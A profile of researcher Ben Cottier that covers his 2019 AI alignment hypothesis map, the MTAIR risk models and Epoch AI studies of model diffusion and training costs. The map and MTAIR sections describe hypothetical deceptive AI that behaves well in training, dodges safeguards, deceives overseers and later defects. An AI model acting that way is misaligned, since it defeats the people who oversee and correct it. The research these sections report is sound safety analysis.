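# Ben Cottier: from AI alignment writing to research at Epoch AI

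## Who is Ben Cottier, and what did he contribute to the debate on AI alignment?

Ben Cottier is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that measures trends in artificial intelligence, and leads its project on AI data centers. His Epoch AI staff profile, *Ben Cottier*, lists a master's degree in AI from the University of Edinburgh and earlier work as a software engineer. Before Epoch he was a research fellow in AI governance and strategy at the think tank Rethink Priorities, according to his profile on the forum LessWrong. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities published his nine-part series on how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to others. His list of posts dates his first report for Epoch, on the cost of training machine learning systems, to 1 February 2023. His public work on AI began earlier, with AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do, or try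 to do, what its overseer intends.

Several terms recur in Cottier's later work. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly six times the estimate for the image generator Stable Diffusion. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters other people can download and run. A 90% interval is a range that an author is 90% confident contains the true value. In advice on his Effective Altruism Forum profile, Cottier describes his own practice of giving every input of a calculation such an interval and carrying the uncertainty through to the result. When he has more than about ten data points and no strong reason to think they are biased, he may set the interval at 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean, using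 a logarithmic scale if the quantity could vary by orders of magnitude.

### The 2019 map of hypotheses

In August 2019, Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), a large diagram with a written commentary. Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to the center's announcement of the post (2019). Cottier seems to have done most of the work, since he thanks Shah in the acknowledgments for "generous feedback and assistance throughout its development".

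Many people had already argued that AI is dangerous, but Cottier and Shah thought there was too little explanation of why anyone should favor one of these arguments over another. Researchers can argue about which safety research is worth doing when they really disagree about an underlying question, such as what kind of machine the first very capable AI will be. A disagreement like this, where a change of mind would change the conclusion, is a "crux". Cottier and Shah wanted to collect the cruxes and show which positions depend on which, so they argued for no single view and kept their more opinionated remarks to the commentary.

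The commentary covers fifteen hypotheses, each phrased as a question. Other boxes in the diagram hold arguments, scenarios and approaches to research. Arrows connect the boxes, some labeled Yes, No or Defer. The authors warned that the arrows show "flows of evidence or soft relations", not logical implication, so a yes to one question makes the next box more plausible without proving it. Some arrows represent a line of reasoning, and a reader who rejects that reasoning has no reason to follow the arrow.

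They deliberately chose only ideas that were closely tied to the problem of artificial systems optimizing against humans and that someone had explained well enough for both of them to find plausible. They left out premises that the AI safety community mostly accepts, such as the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

One path through the diagram begins at the box "Agentive AGI?", which represents the question of whether the first AGI will be best understood as a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. "Goal-directed" describes behavior that carries over to new circumstances and involves gathering power and resources.

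If the answer is yes, an agent of this kind that meets a safeguard will look for the nearest strategy that the safeguard does not block. It may also have reason to deceive its overseers and behave well until it no longer needs to. This leads to a second box, "Inconspicuous failure?", which covers whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognize or anticipate. If it would be, trial and error is of little use, because the first error anyone notices may already be catastrophic. The path therefore ends with the research aim of near proof-level assurance that the system is aligned before anyone relies on it. Cottier and Shah associated this line of thought most with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California.

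If the answer is no, the main alternative on the map is Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of specialized systems that together reach superintelligent ability without forming one agent. Failures in such a world should be easier to see, and the authors thought it more likely that people could then relax their approach and use feedback to correct course.

Even if the answer is no, there are still risks. People might build agents anyway, because agents are more efficient or easier to think about. An agent might also arise by accident out of something else. The box "Creeping failure?" describes a more gradual danger, in which each step toward reliance on AI is worthwhile on its own, but small problems accumulate until society depends on a system that can collapse or drift away from human values.

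Some researchers prefer not to answer the first question yet, because they think nobody understands agency well enough. Cottier and Shah took this view seriously. They called the question a strong crux but conceded that goal-directedness had no formal definition, so much of their map depends on a notion that was still vague.

Three further groups of hypotheses affect the same choice between proof and feedback. The first concerns discontinuity, and the authors distinguished two kinds that published work had tended to conflate. Capabilities might jump on the way to AGI, through an algorithmic insight, a new architecture or a scale-up in resources, or they might jump from AGI onward, most likely because the system improves itself. Either jump would leave less time to correct mistakes. Fast takeoff had been a central assumption of the early arguments for AI risk, but the authors reported that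 support for it had apparently fallen significantly within a few years, with the writing of Paul Christiano and Katja Grace a key influence. The authors could not tell whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined the debate.

Another question is whether current machine learning will scale to human-level general intelligence without fundamental changes in its methods. Much of the value of safety work on present-day systems depends on the answer, and people doing that work admitted that a paradigm change could make a lot of it irrelevant. But someone who believes that machine learning will scale in capability may still see a reason to do foundational research, because they think alignment needs a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

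Corrigibility, the last of the three, is the disposition of an AI system to help its overseer and to keep improving its model of what the overseer wants. Christiano hoped that corrigible systems have a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a system that starts out roughly right will correct its own small errors and move toward full alignment unless a large disturbance pushes it out. Cottier and Shah thought the definition was vague and were unsure whether corrigibility was feasible. They saw the main dispute as how much theory the idea needs. At one extreme, researchers would work it out through experiments with tight feedback loops, which assumes ample time and therefore no discontinuity. At the other, they would first need a new mathematical theory of preferences.

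### What readers found missing

In the comments under the post, one reader pointed out that the map covers only accidents. It leaves out misuse, where people direct a well-functioning AI to do harm, and structural risks, such as AI making nuclear war more likely. Cottier agreed that these deserved similar work and said the scope partly reflected his personal interest. He also doubted that there was enough literature on them to map, but added that he was probably misjudging this because he was behind on his reading. The reader replied that the literature is thin partly because people write about "AI risk" when they mean accidents, so others never learn that the other categories exist.

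The same reader's second objection is more fundamental because it also concerns accidents. Whether feedback can correct course depends on technical facts about the system, but also on whether developers will use the feedback. The map did not include this second question, although Shah, one of its two authors, had a definite view on it. He thought developers would use the feedback, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. The reader's impression was that many at MIRI expected developers merely to patch problems, and he noted that an institution bears only part of the harm of extinction. Cottier called the question "a real crux" and agreed that the work should expand in that direction.

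The diagram also has no box for timelines, meaning how soon AGI will arrive. Timelines affect the choice at the end of the path, because someone who expects AGI soon may think near proof-level assurance is desirable but not pursue it, since it would come too late. Cottier replied that he and Shah had not tried to account fully for timelines, and that the diagram "was not even designed to guide what people should work on", though it could be used for that.

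Other readers questioned the diagram's arrows. One asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to humans being economically outcompeted, but not to the failure to give an AI the intended goal. Cottier was no longer certain of the original reason. He offered a new one, that AI systems competing with humans are to some degree optimizing against them, and said the connection the reader proposed was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". In October 2021 another reader noted that no arrow ran from comprehensive AI services to correcting course through feedback, although good tools would obviously help with that. The criticism is fair, since the authors' commentary links a world without unified agents to feedback. The same reader had begun rebuilding the diagram in belief network software to attach probabilities to it, and asked whether anyone still used the diagram. By then a team that included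 Cottier was doing similar work.

### From the map to a model

In between, Cottier had examined the map's "Mesa-optimisation?" box separately. It concerns whether an optimization process will produce another optimizer with its own objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term for cases in which a trained model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimizer. The standard comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness but produced creatures that pursue pleasure even when it does nothing for fitness.

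In 2020 Cottier asked on the AI Alignment Forum whether the danger depends on the usual separation between training and use. He suggested that if a model keeps learning after release, further updates might catch a bad objective. Evan Hubinger answered that continual learning changes little. At any moment, a continually learning model is equivalent to one that trained on every earlier step and is now in use, and a catastrophe is by definition something no later update can repair. Cottier explained that he had mainly meant deception, where a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later. He admitted he had phrased the question more strongly than he believed in order to draw replies. Hubinger then conceded that continual updating might make it harder for a deceptive model to defect, but he was not sure this was good, because an early defection that people can recover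 from at least serves as a warning.

Cottier continued this work in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which David Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander led. "Transformative" AI is AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project's summary report, describes the work as building on the Cottier–Shah diagram. The team added further debates, including the possible paths to human-level AI, and rebuilt the diagram in Analytica, a program for quantitative decision models. An arrow now meant that information about one box changes the probability of another. Cottier wrote two of the eight posts that Manheim collected in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), one on learned optimization and one on the impact of safety research, and co-wrote a third on how things could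 go wrong.

His post *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (2021) shows what the change from map to model involved. The example is an algorithm meant to find the shortest way out of any maze. In all the training mazes the doors are red, the exit included. What comes out of training may be a very efficient search for red doors: the ability carries over to new mazes and the intended goal does not. Cottier broke a failure of this kind in an advanced AI into four conditions, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

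1. The system contains a mesa-optimizer.
2. The mesa-optimizer acts aligned in training, but its objective does not hold up elsewhere.
3. This partial alignment is not safe enough to make the system corrigible.
4. People fail to stop the system's deployment.

The probability of failure is therefore the product of four conditional probabilities. A reader who assigns 50% to each gets about 6%, while one who assigns 90% to each gets about 66%, so moderate disagreements about each step produce a very large disagreement about the final probability.

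For the first step, Cottier began with a prior probability and updated it on three analogies: present machine learning, firms within an economy, and humans under natural selection. He used a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the analogies as independent evidence and so can give too much weight to arguments that resemble one another. For the third step, he returned to the basin of corrigibility from 2019 and weighed it against deception. He compared a deceptive system to an employee on trial who works hard until he has the job and then does the minimum. One argument for expecting deception is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to deceive, whereas corrigibility requires it to point at one particular thing, the objective its designers had in mind. An argument against is that a deceptive system has to care about what happens after the current round of training and protect its goal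 from modification. Cottier did not decide which was more likely, and thought the answer depended on empirical facts about training. He also allowed that tools for inspecting a model's internals could make matters worse if a deceptive system learned to exploit their weaknesses.

*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021), which Cottier wrote with Eth and Sammy Martin, filled several gaps that readers had complained about. It covers misuse, where an AI obeys its developers and the danger comes from the developers themselves. It also includes a separate route to disaster through competition between people who each control a well-behaved AI. "Correct course as we go", an approach on the 2019 diagram, became a module whose result depends on corrigibility, deception and the speed of progress. Cottier, Eth and Martin acknowledged weaknesses in another part of the model,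 on loss of control, where AI systems gain influence bit by bit and no single project takes over. The logic of that part was more binary than they thought justified, it ignored recovery from a temporary loss of control, and it left out worlds in which some advanced systems are aligned and others are not.

The probability estimates were the weak part of the project. Manheim's *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post of the series, reported that the team had tried its methods for eliciting expert opinion only on its own members. Experts disagreed about what a mesa-optimizer was, so they would have been estimating the probabilities of different things. Manheim acknowledged that the conceptual model might prove more valuable than any estimates. The 2022 summary accordingly presents software that *can* take in probabilities, along with an extensive account of the debates.

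Later researchers built on MTAIR and identified its limits. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) surveyed experts on the grounds that many opinions in the field have not been written down, so a literature review like MTAIR's cannot find them. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), Valentin Meyer used language models to extract models like MTAIR's from written arguments, because the MTAIR team had had to build its own by hand. The field has largely not yet achieved what MTAIR set out to do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most analysis of catastrophic AI risk as still primarily qualitative, with disagreement handled through narrative and scenarios and seldom through explicit probabilities.

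Recent evidence helps test some of the 2019 hypotheses more than others. It is most useful on discontinuity, because Cottier and Shah named a scale-up in resources as one possible cause of a jump. Cottier's June 2026 figures, in Epoch AI's list of his work, show the record for computing capacity at a single data center doubling every seven months since August 2024. This growth is extremely fast but steady, which counts somewhat against a jump from resources alone. A jump from a new algorithm, or from AI that improves itself, remains as open a possibility as before. Progress on corrigibility and hidden failure is harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where there is still "high uncertainty", according to its foreword.

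## How do AI capabilities spread from the leading developers to others?

Readers of the 2019 map had told Cottier that safety depends partly on how AI developers behave. At Rethink Priorities, he studied the related question of how many capable developers there will be and how far apart they will be. The resulting December 2022 series, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, starts from OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 in May 2020.

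Cottier used "diffusion" to mean an actor acquiring some product of AI research, such as a trained model, a dataset, a piece of code or an algorithmic insight. The acquired version need only do roughly the same job as the original. He thought diffusion mattered because it affects who leads AI development, by how much, and how many others could plausibly build transformative AI. It can also bring transformative AI sooner, since the leader can use what others share.

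He spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted some 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. The core is nine case studies, one of them GPT-3 itself. Seven of the nine models are "GPT-3-like", meaning dense text-predicting models (all the parameters are active on every input) trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. Cottier looked at four mechanisms of diffusion:

- Open publication: the authors make the artifact public, or permit someone else to.
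- Replication: another developer trains a model from scratch with an identical architecture, and its benchmark scores differ from the original's by no more than 2%.
- Incremental research: a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets something comparable or better.
- Multiple discovery: two actors arrive at the same idea independently.

He left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have played a part so far.

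### Why GPT-3 was slow to spread

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, only 7 months after GPT-3 was published, in December 2020, but did not publish it for another year. A successful replication of GPT-3 took 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. In the meantime, other developers built nine GPT-3-like models through incremental research, and none of them made the weights widely accessible. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from a company with a focus on machine learning and more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with academia or a state body.

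The main obstacle was compute. For an average project of this kind, Cottier estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as labor (90% interval 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text for GPT-3. The second obstacle was expertise. The labor estimate covers only salaries, so it understates how hard it was to find people who had trained models of this size. A developer could partly make up for a lack of expertise by spending more on compute. Cottier thought only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 with a compute budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, a developer could afford failed attempts and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

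Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that sped up diffusion. Interest surged when people began posting demonstrations on Twitter, some time after the GPT-3 paper came out. He ranked sponsored compute second. The cloud company CoreWeave gave free computing to EleutherAI, an independent research collective, and French research agencies provided €3 million to train BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience collaboration.

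Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but Cottier thinks they lacked insight into how useful large language models are and how predictably scaling improves them. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. To judge how surprising GPT-3 was, he combined three estimates of when experts would have expected such a model. The average trend in training compute suggested 25 months after the actual date, a version of the trend adjusted for unusually large models 2 months, and a researcher's offhand remark 12 months. Weighted at 30%, 50% and 20%, these give about 11 months. The evidence is thin, as Cottier acknowledges with his wide intervals, and GPT-3 may not have been what started the work at DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, told him that colleagues had begun scaling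 up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

Some of what is needed to rebuild a closed model can still become public. OpenAI never released the software it had used to train GPT-3, but in 2021 researchers extended Megatron-LM, a public codebase from Nvidia, to train very large models efficiently. Meta then drew on it to build OPT-175B, as did AI21 Labs for Jurassic-1-Jumbo and EleutherAI for GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier called this a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of related artifacts makes it easier for others to produce the model itself. Published details have the same effect. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and Cottier estimated that this saved the group a month.

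### Where to intervene

Cottier also asked whether it is harder to build such a model or to use it on a large scale. He defined the "largest viable deployment" as the highest-output deployment that some actor could already carry out and would find worth the cost, such as a large automated disinformation campaign. He estimated that the compute for the largest viable deployment would cost 20% as much as developing the model (90% interval 10 to 68%). Generating text equal to 1% of all tweets for a year would cost about $160,000 in compute, and running a coding assistant for a million programmers would cost about $2 million.

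Anyone who can afford to develop a model can probably afford to deploy it, so Cottier concluded that efforts to limit diffusion should concentrate on development, where the barriers are higher. He favored this focus also because he expected much of the existential risk to come from misaligned AI, and restricting deployment by other people reduces that risk less than it reduces the risk of misuse.

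The calculation is rough, and in February 2023 Cottier added a note that he had updated his view of how the two costs compare. He also wrote later that he may have overestimated how hard it is to run BLOOM, which he had said would take a top computer science graduate three months. If running a model is easier than he thought, the case for acting at the development stage is stronger, because even fewer people would fail to run one.

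His policy goals were to delay transformative AI, to have fewer actors in the lead, and to help the more responsible ones stay there. He wanted outside scrutiny of those leaders too, and support for some research elsewhere, mainly on alignment. Compute seemed to him the best input to control, but he left it aside because others had already written about it. His own proposals concern data and ideas:

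- Developers should stop releasing large new datasets openly.
- They could offer "structured access" to data, under which outsiders train models on a dataset without receiving a copy.
- Leading labs should spend more on information security.
- They should also talk privately about the risks of disclosing key insights. Cottier guessed that such talks had a 20% chance of leading the top developers to publish one less major insight a year.

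He thought these steps were "probably worth doing" but wanted more research before anyone took them.

Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos argued in TIME in November 2024 that open models bring more people from more parts of the world into AI development, and that people with few resources find ways to do more with less. She said the AI in India's public services runs almost entirely on open models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, added that society needs an open version of any model that becomes basic infrastructure, so that people can find out where problems come from. His example was Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator whose training data critics could search for bias and copyright infringement.

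That example is a problem for Cottier's advice on datasets, because structured access as he described it lets outsiders train on the data but would not by itself let them inspect it. Seger's argument is less of a problem for him, because he was mainly concerned with the few developers at the frontier, and most of the benefits she described do not require the best model.

### Objections to the diffusion study

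Commenters on the series doubted that OPT-175B was a replication of GPT-3. It came within about 2% of GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, but people who used both models found it much worse. Cottier agreed. In January 2023 he added that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3, and he told a commenter that he would probably no longer count OPT-175B as a success. The 23-month figure is therefore too low as an estimate of the time it took to produce a model that was as good as GPT-3 in practice.

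Cottier treated EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, which used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, as a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3, but that classification is doubtful. Sid Black, one of the model's main developers, told him that the group probably could have succeeded if CoreWeave had offered more chips. Black lowered this to a 40–50% chance after reading a draft in which Cottier was skeptical. By one participant's account, EleutherAI could have trained a full-size GPT-3 and partly chose not to. If so, GPT-3's slow spread was partly a result of choice as well as cost.

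Another reader asked about image generators, where small companies had matched OpenAI's DALL-E 2 much faster than developers had matched GPT-3. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion took about one-sixth of GPT-3's training compute and that newer chips were up to six times as efficient, which together would make it roughly 36 times cheaper to train. This fits his theory that compute is the bottleneck. It also means that GPT-3's slow diffusion is not evidence that cheaper models spread slowly. He guessed that if his cases did not generalize at all, his probabilities for his broader claims would shift by 20 percentage points on average.

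The study also barely covers people changing jobs. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic employed the people who had made GPT-3, and guessed that the company had privately matched the model by mid-2021. None of the four mechanisms describes this movement of people well, and it may be one of the fastest ways knowledge spreads.

### How the forecasts turned out

Cottier made two forecasts that can now be roughly checked. He was 70% confident that the top three developers of language models, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed on average in what they published. He expected stronger models to give them more reason to protect a lead, guard commercial secrets, avoid regulation and prevent misuse.

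This appears to have come true. In all nine of his case studies, the developers had published the architecture, hyperparameters and details of the training process. A year later, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) left GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 out of part of its analysis because the techniques they used were not public. The data Epoch AI published in May 2026 give no training compute for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, is an exception, but it scored well below GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same week and kept closed.

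The other forecast, at 65%, was that Google would open-source fewer of its best-performing language models, and it is harder to score. Google's leading Gemini models are available only through its own services, as Cottier expected, but PaLM, its best model in 2022, was also closed, so there was little room for a decrease. Google has also kept releasing smaller open-weight models called Gemma, with new generations in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The forecast holds if "best-performing" means the flagship models and looks wrong if it includes the best of the smaller ones.

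### Which companies produced the ideas

Cottier's next study of the subject, *Who is leading in AI?*, used statistics instead of case studies. He and his coauthors compared companies by publications, citations, largest training runs, and how often other developers adopted their innovations.

The last measure comes closest to tracking diffusion directly. Cottier and colleagues identified 26 innovations from industry, such as the Transformer architecture that underlies modern language models, and checked which of them appeared in the ten largest publicly documented language models. They counted 55 adoptions of ideas from Google (excluding DeepMind), 19 from OpenAI and 13 from Meta. Google originated 14 of the innovations and built only one of the ten models, PaLM. PaLM could therefore account for at most 14 of the 55 adoptions, so at least 41 were in models built by other developers.

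Google led in training compute for much of the 2010s, and the compute used in its largest announced run grew about ten-million-fold in 11 years. OpenAI's grew about a million-fold in six, and by 2023 it held the record with GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic, which was only two years old and had many former OpenAI employees, had trained Claude 2 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, not far behind PaLM 2. Google's rivals had built on its published research and caught up within a few years, which supports Cottier's belief that insights are the most important thing a developer can give away.

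The paper's citation analysis covers 66,175 publications from 2010 to mid-2023. DeepMind averaged 47 citations per author per year, the Chinese company SenseTime 37 and Microsoft 26. Other Chinese companies received far fewer, including Huawei and Tencent, even though both published a great deal. Epoch AI has since found that the capabilities of Chinese models trailed those of American models by an average of seven months from 2023 on, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

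Some of these rankings could easily change. The publication database had missed so much of OpenAI's work that the authors added 82 papers by hand, which cut OpenAI's figure from 163 citations per author per year to 96. If they had not counted prompting as an innovation, Meta would have overtaken OpenAI in adoptions. Google's lead in adoptions is large enough that such choices would not reverse it. A deeper problem is that the method can only count what companies disclose, and they were already disclosing less about their most advanced models.

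### How far behind are open models?

In November 2024 Cottier returned to open models as lead researcher on a report for Epoch AI. The report compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Cottier told TIME that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Llama also took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the coding benchmark WeirdML.

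Later estimates of the lag are mostly shorter. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Much of that period came before Cottier's report, so a good part of the difference must come from the method rather than from open models catching up.

The newer estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each level of the index, it measures how long after the first closed model an open model arrived, then averages these lags. An open model counts as having caught up when the difference in scores is not statistically significant. The same open model can have very different lags at different levels. Llama 3.1 405B came 16 months after GPT-4, but on the index it also matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so by this measure there was no gap for several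 weeks. The lag is long at some levels and very short at others, and the average is a few months.

The estimated lag also depends on how strictly a match is defined. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026. For each day, they measured how far back they had to go to find a leading model that was not significantly better than the best open one. The average was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. Measuring the gap in points avoids this choice but doesn't show how long the next open model will take to close it. In early 2025, for example, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 was 20 percentage points ahead of the best downloadable model on a test of graduate-level science.

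The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the team that runs WeirdML, used 17 benchmarks and set a series of score thresholds on each. The team measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several in September 2024 and the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 followed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The current lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, close to Epoch's figure, and 8 to 10 months on private ones, where developers cannot see the questions. In both groups the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

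This is probably because developers of open models train more toward public tests, either deliberately or by failing to filter the questions out of their data. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues more mildly that Chinese open-model labs focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind, but that their models are still strong. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade their performance, and because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks. Private tests are still probably the better guide to real work, where nobody has seen the questions in advance. Epoch's analysts acknowledge that their index may understate the gap, both because open models may be trained more toward public tests and because closed labs do not always release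 their best models.

The 2024 report treated the lag as a useful delay, during which governments and labs can study a new capability before everyone can download a model that has it. The delay varies by capability. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its studies, puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. That month, Epoch researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

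## What does it cost to train and use a frontier model?

Compute had been the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, and in his first report at Epoch AI, Cottier tried to measure how fast developers' spending on compute was growing. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covers 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. It counts only the final training run, which produces the released model, and not earlier experiments or failed attempts. The cost of compute for that run roughly tripled each year, growing by 0.49 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56.

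Developers seldom publish how many chips they used or for how long, so Cottier estimated the cost from training compute. He divided it by the computation that a dollar of hardware delivers over its working life, assuming that developers replace their chips after two years and get 35% of the chips' theoretical speed. For most systems he didn't know which chips were used either, so he relied on the general trend for graphics processors (GPUs), whose computation per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. For the 48 systems whose actual chip he could look up, he found slightly slower growth in training cost.

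The cost of the 25 "large-scale" systems since late 2015 grew much more slowly, by 0.2 OOM a year (90% interval 0.1 to 0.4), or about 1.6x. Cottier pointed out that this could not last, since average systems would soon cost more than the largest ones. He still took it as evidence that spending on the largest systems was growing more slowly.

That judgment shaped his forecast of when the most expensive training run would pass $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. Extending the trend of 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from the most expensive system in his data, Google's Minerva at $3.27 million, gives 2032. His best guess was 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. That guess assumes a cost of $380 million in 2025, growing by 0.2 OOM a year. Cottier warned that these adjustments rested partly on intuition.

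### Three ways to count the cost

A year later, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues published a fuller study, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). It estimated costs for 41 frontier models, defined as those among the ten with the most training compute at their release. Coauthors Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej came from Stanford, where they work on the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Tamay Besiroglu and David Owen, Cottier's coauthors on the 2023 comparison of AI companies, were at Epoch AI. Owen is now a senior researcher there studying AI capabilities, according to the author notes in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Epoch AI's summary of the study. Robi Rahman, who managed Epoch AI's database of models, has since moved to AI governance work at MIRI.

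Their preferred method charges a training run for the value that its hardware loses while the run lasts, plus electricity. This is the amortized cost. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, so the team set the rate of loss, r, equal to the rate at which GPUs improve per dollar, 0.14 OOM a year. A chip is therefore worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. The calculation has two steps:

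start value per chip = purchase price per chip ÷ 10^(r × years between the chip's availability and the start of training)

amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours of training ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The second step is a linear approximation, which the team used because they could often estimate chip-hours without knowing the number of chips or the length of the run.

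Suppose a developer buys 10,000 chips for $300 million, or $30,000 each, including each chip's share of the servers and network. If training starts a year after the chips became available, they are worth about $217 million. A 90-day run uses up about 8% of that value, so its amortized cost is about $17 million. With the two-year hardware life that Cottier assumed in 2023, the same run would cost $37 million, more than twice as much, because 90 days is about an eighth of two years.

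For Nvidia chips, the team started from published prices and added the cost of the rest of the server and the network. Google does not sell its own AI chips, called TPUs, so the team estimated a price of about $5,000 each, the geometric mean of an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. The TPU estimates are less certain than the Nvidia ones, and they affect the trend.

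The second method multiplies chip-hours by the price a cloud company would have charged to rent the chips. It is much simpler, but it overstates the cost for developers that own their hardware or have a private deal. Since list prices are negotiable, the team used the rate for a three-year commitment as the closest match to what developers pay.

The third method covers a model's whole development, and the team applied it only to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They multiplied the compute of the final training run by a factor (median 2.2, 90% interval 1.2 to 4) to account for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. They then added the pay of the research staff. To estimate it, they counted the contributors named on each paper, guessed how much of their time each one gave (a median of 20% for most models) and assumed a median compensation of $330,000 a year, including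 equity.

### What the 2024 study found

The amortized cost of frontier models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. An estimate based on cloud prices gave 2.5x, which supports the trend, though both methods depend on the same chip-hours. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the rate to about 2.9x, close to the doubling every eight months that *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reported for the largest models.

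GPT-4 was the most expensive model, at $40 million for the final training run, followed by Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost $800 million, twenty times as much. The cost of the run is the relevant figure for a developer that keeps its chips busy for years. A newcomer has to raise something closer to the price of the hardware, or find a company willing to rent it chips.

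On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortized cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. For the four models with estimates of full development costs, staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total, or 19 to 33% excluding equity. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, which Cottier and colleagues suspect is too high because Google listed 941 contributors, and many probably did very little on the project.

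Estimates for single models are rough. The team's 90% interval for the amortized cost of a GPU-trained model runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. They could check only two models against developers' reports. OPT-175B's final run cost $1.98 million, based on Meta's logbook, while the team estimated $1.5 million at cloud prices and $700,000 amortized. For BLOOM, the final run's share of the project's energy use suggests a cost of about $1.2 million, which is between the cloud-price and amortized estimates. The amortized estimate was too low in both cases. The reported figures may reflect rental rates, so this doesn't show that the method fails for developers that own their chips, but it is a reason to treat GPT-4's $40 million as a low estimate.

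The study also leaves out training data purchases, data center buildings and staff, and interest on loans. Cottier and colleagues call the data and building costs "potentially significant".

If costs keep growing like this, only a few large companies and governments will be able to pay for frontier models. Cottier and his co-authors thought that having so few developers might make it easier to coordinate on responsible development. But they also noted that a small group would then control a very powerful technology with little public oversight, and that academics and the wider public would have less say in how it develops. They did not try to settle which consideration matters more.

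### Why the estimates changed

The estimated growth rate for the largest models rose from 1.6x a year in the first study to 2.4x in the second. Much of the difference comes from how Cottier selected models in 2023, when he took those far above the compute trend of their time. Early outliers such as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had used so much compute that later ones looked small by comparison. A retest in an appendix to the 2024 study shows that this rule leaves out many of the cheaper early models, which makes cost growth look slower. Ranking models by compute at release avoids this. The newer data also run to the end of 2023 and include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, both far more expensive than anything in the first dataset. The slowdown Cottier thought he saw in 2023 was probably due largely to his selection rule.

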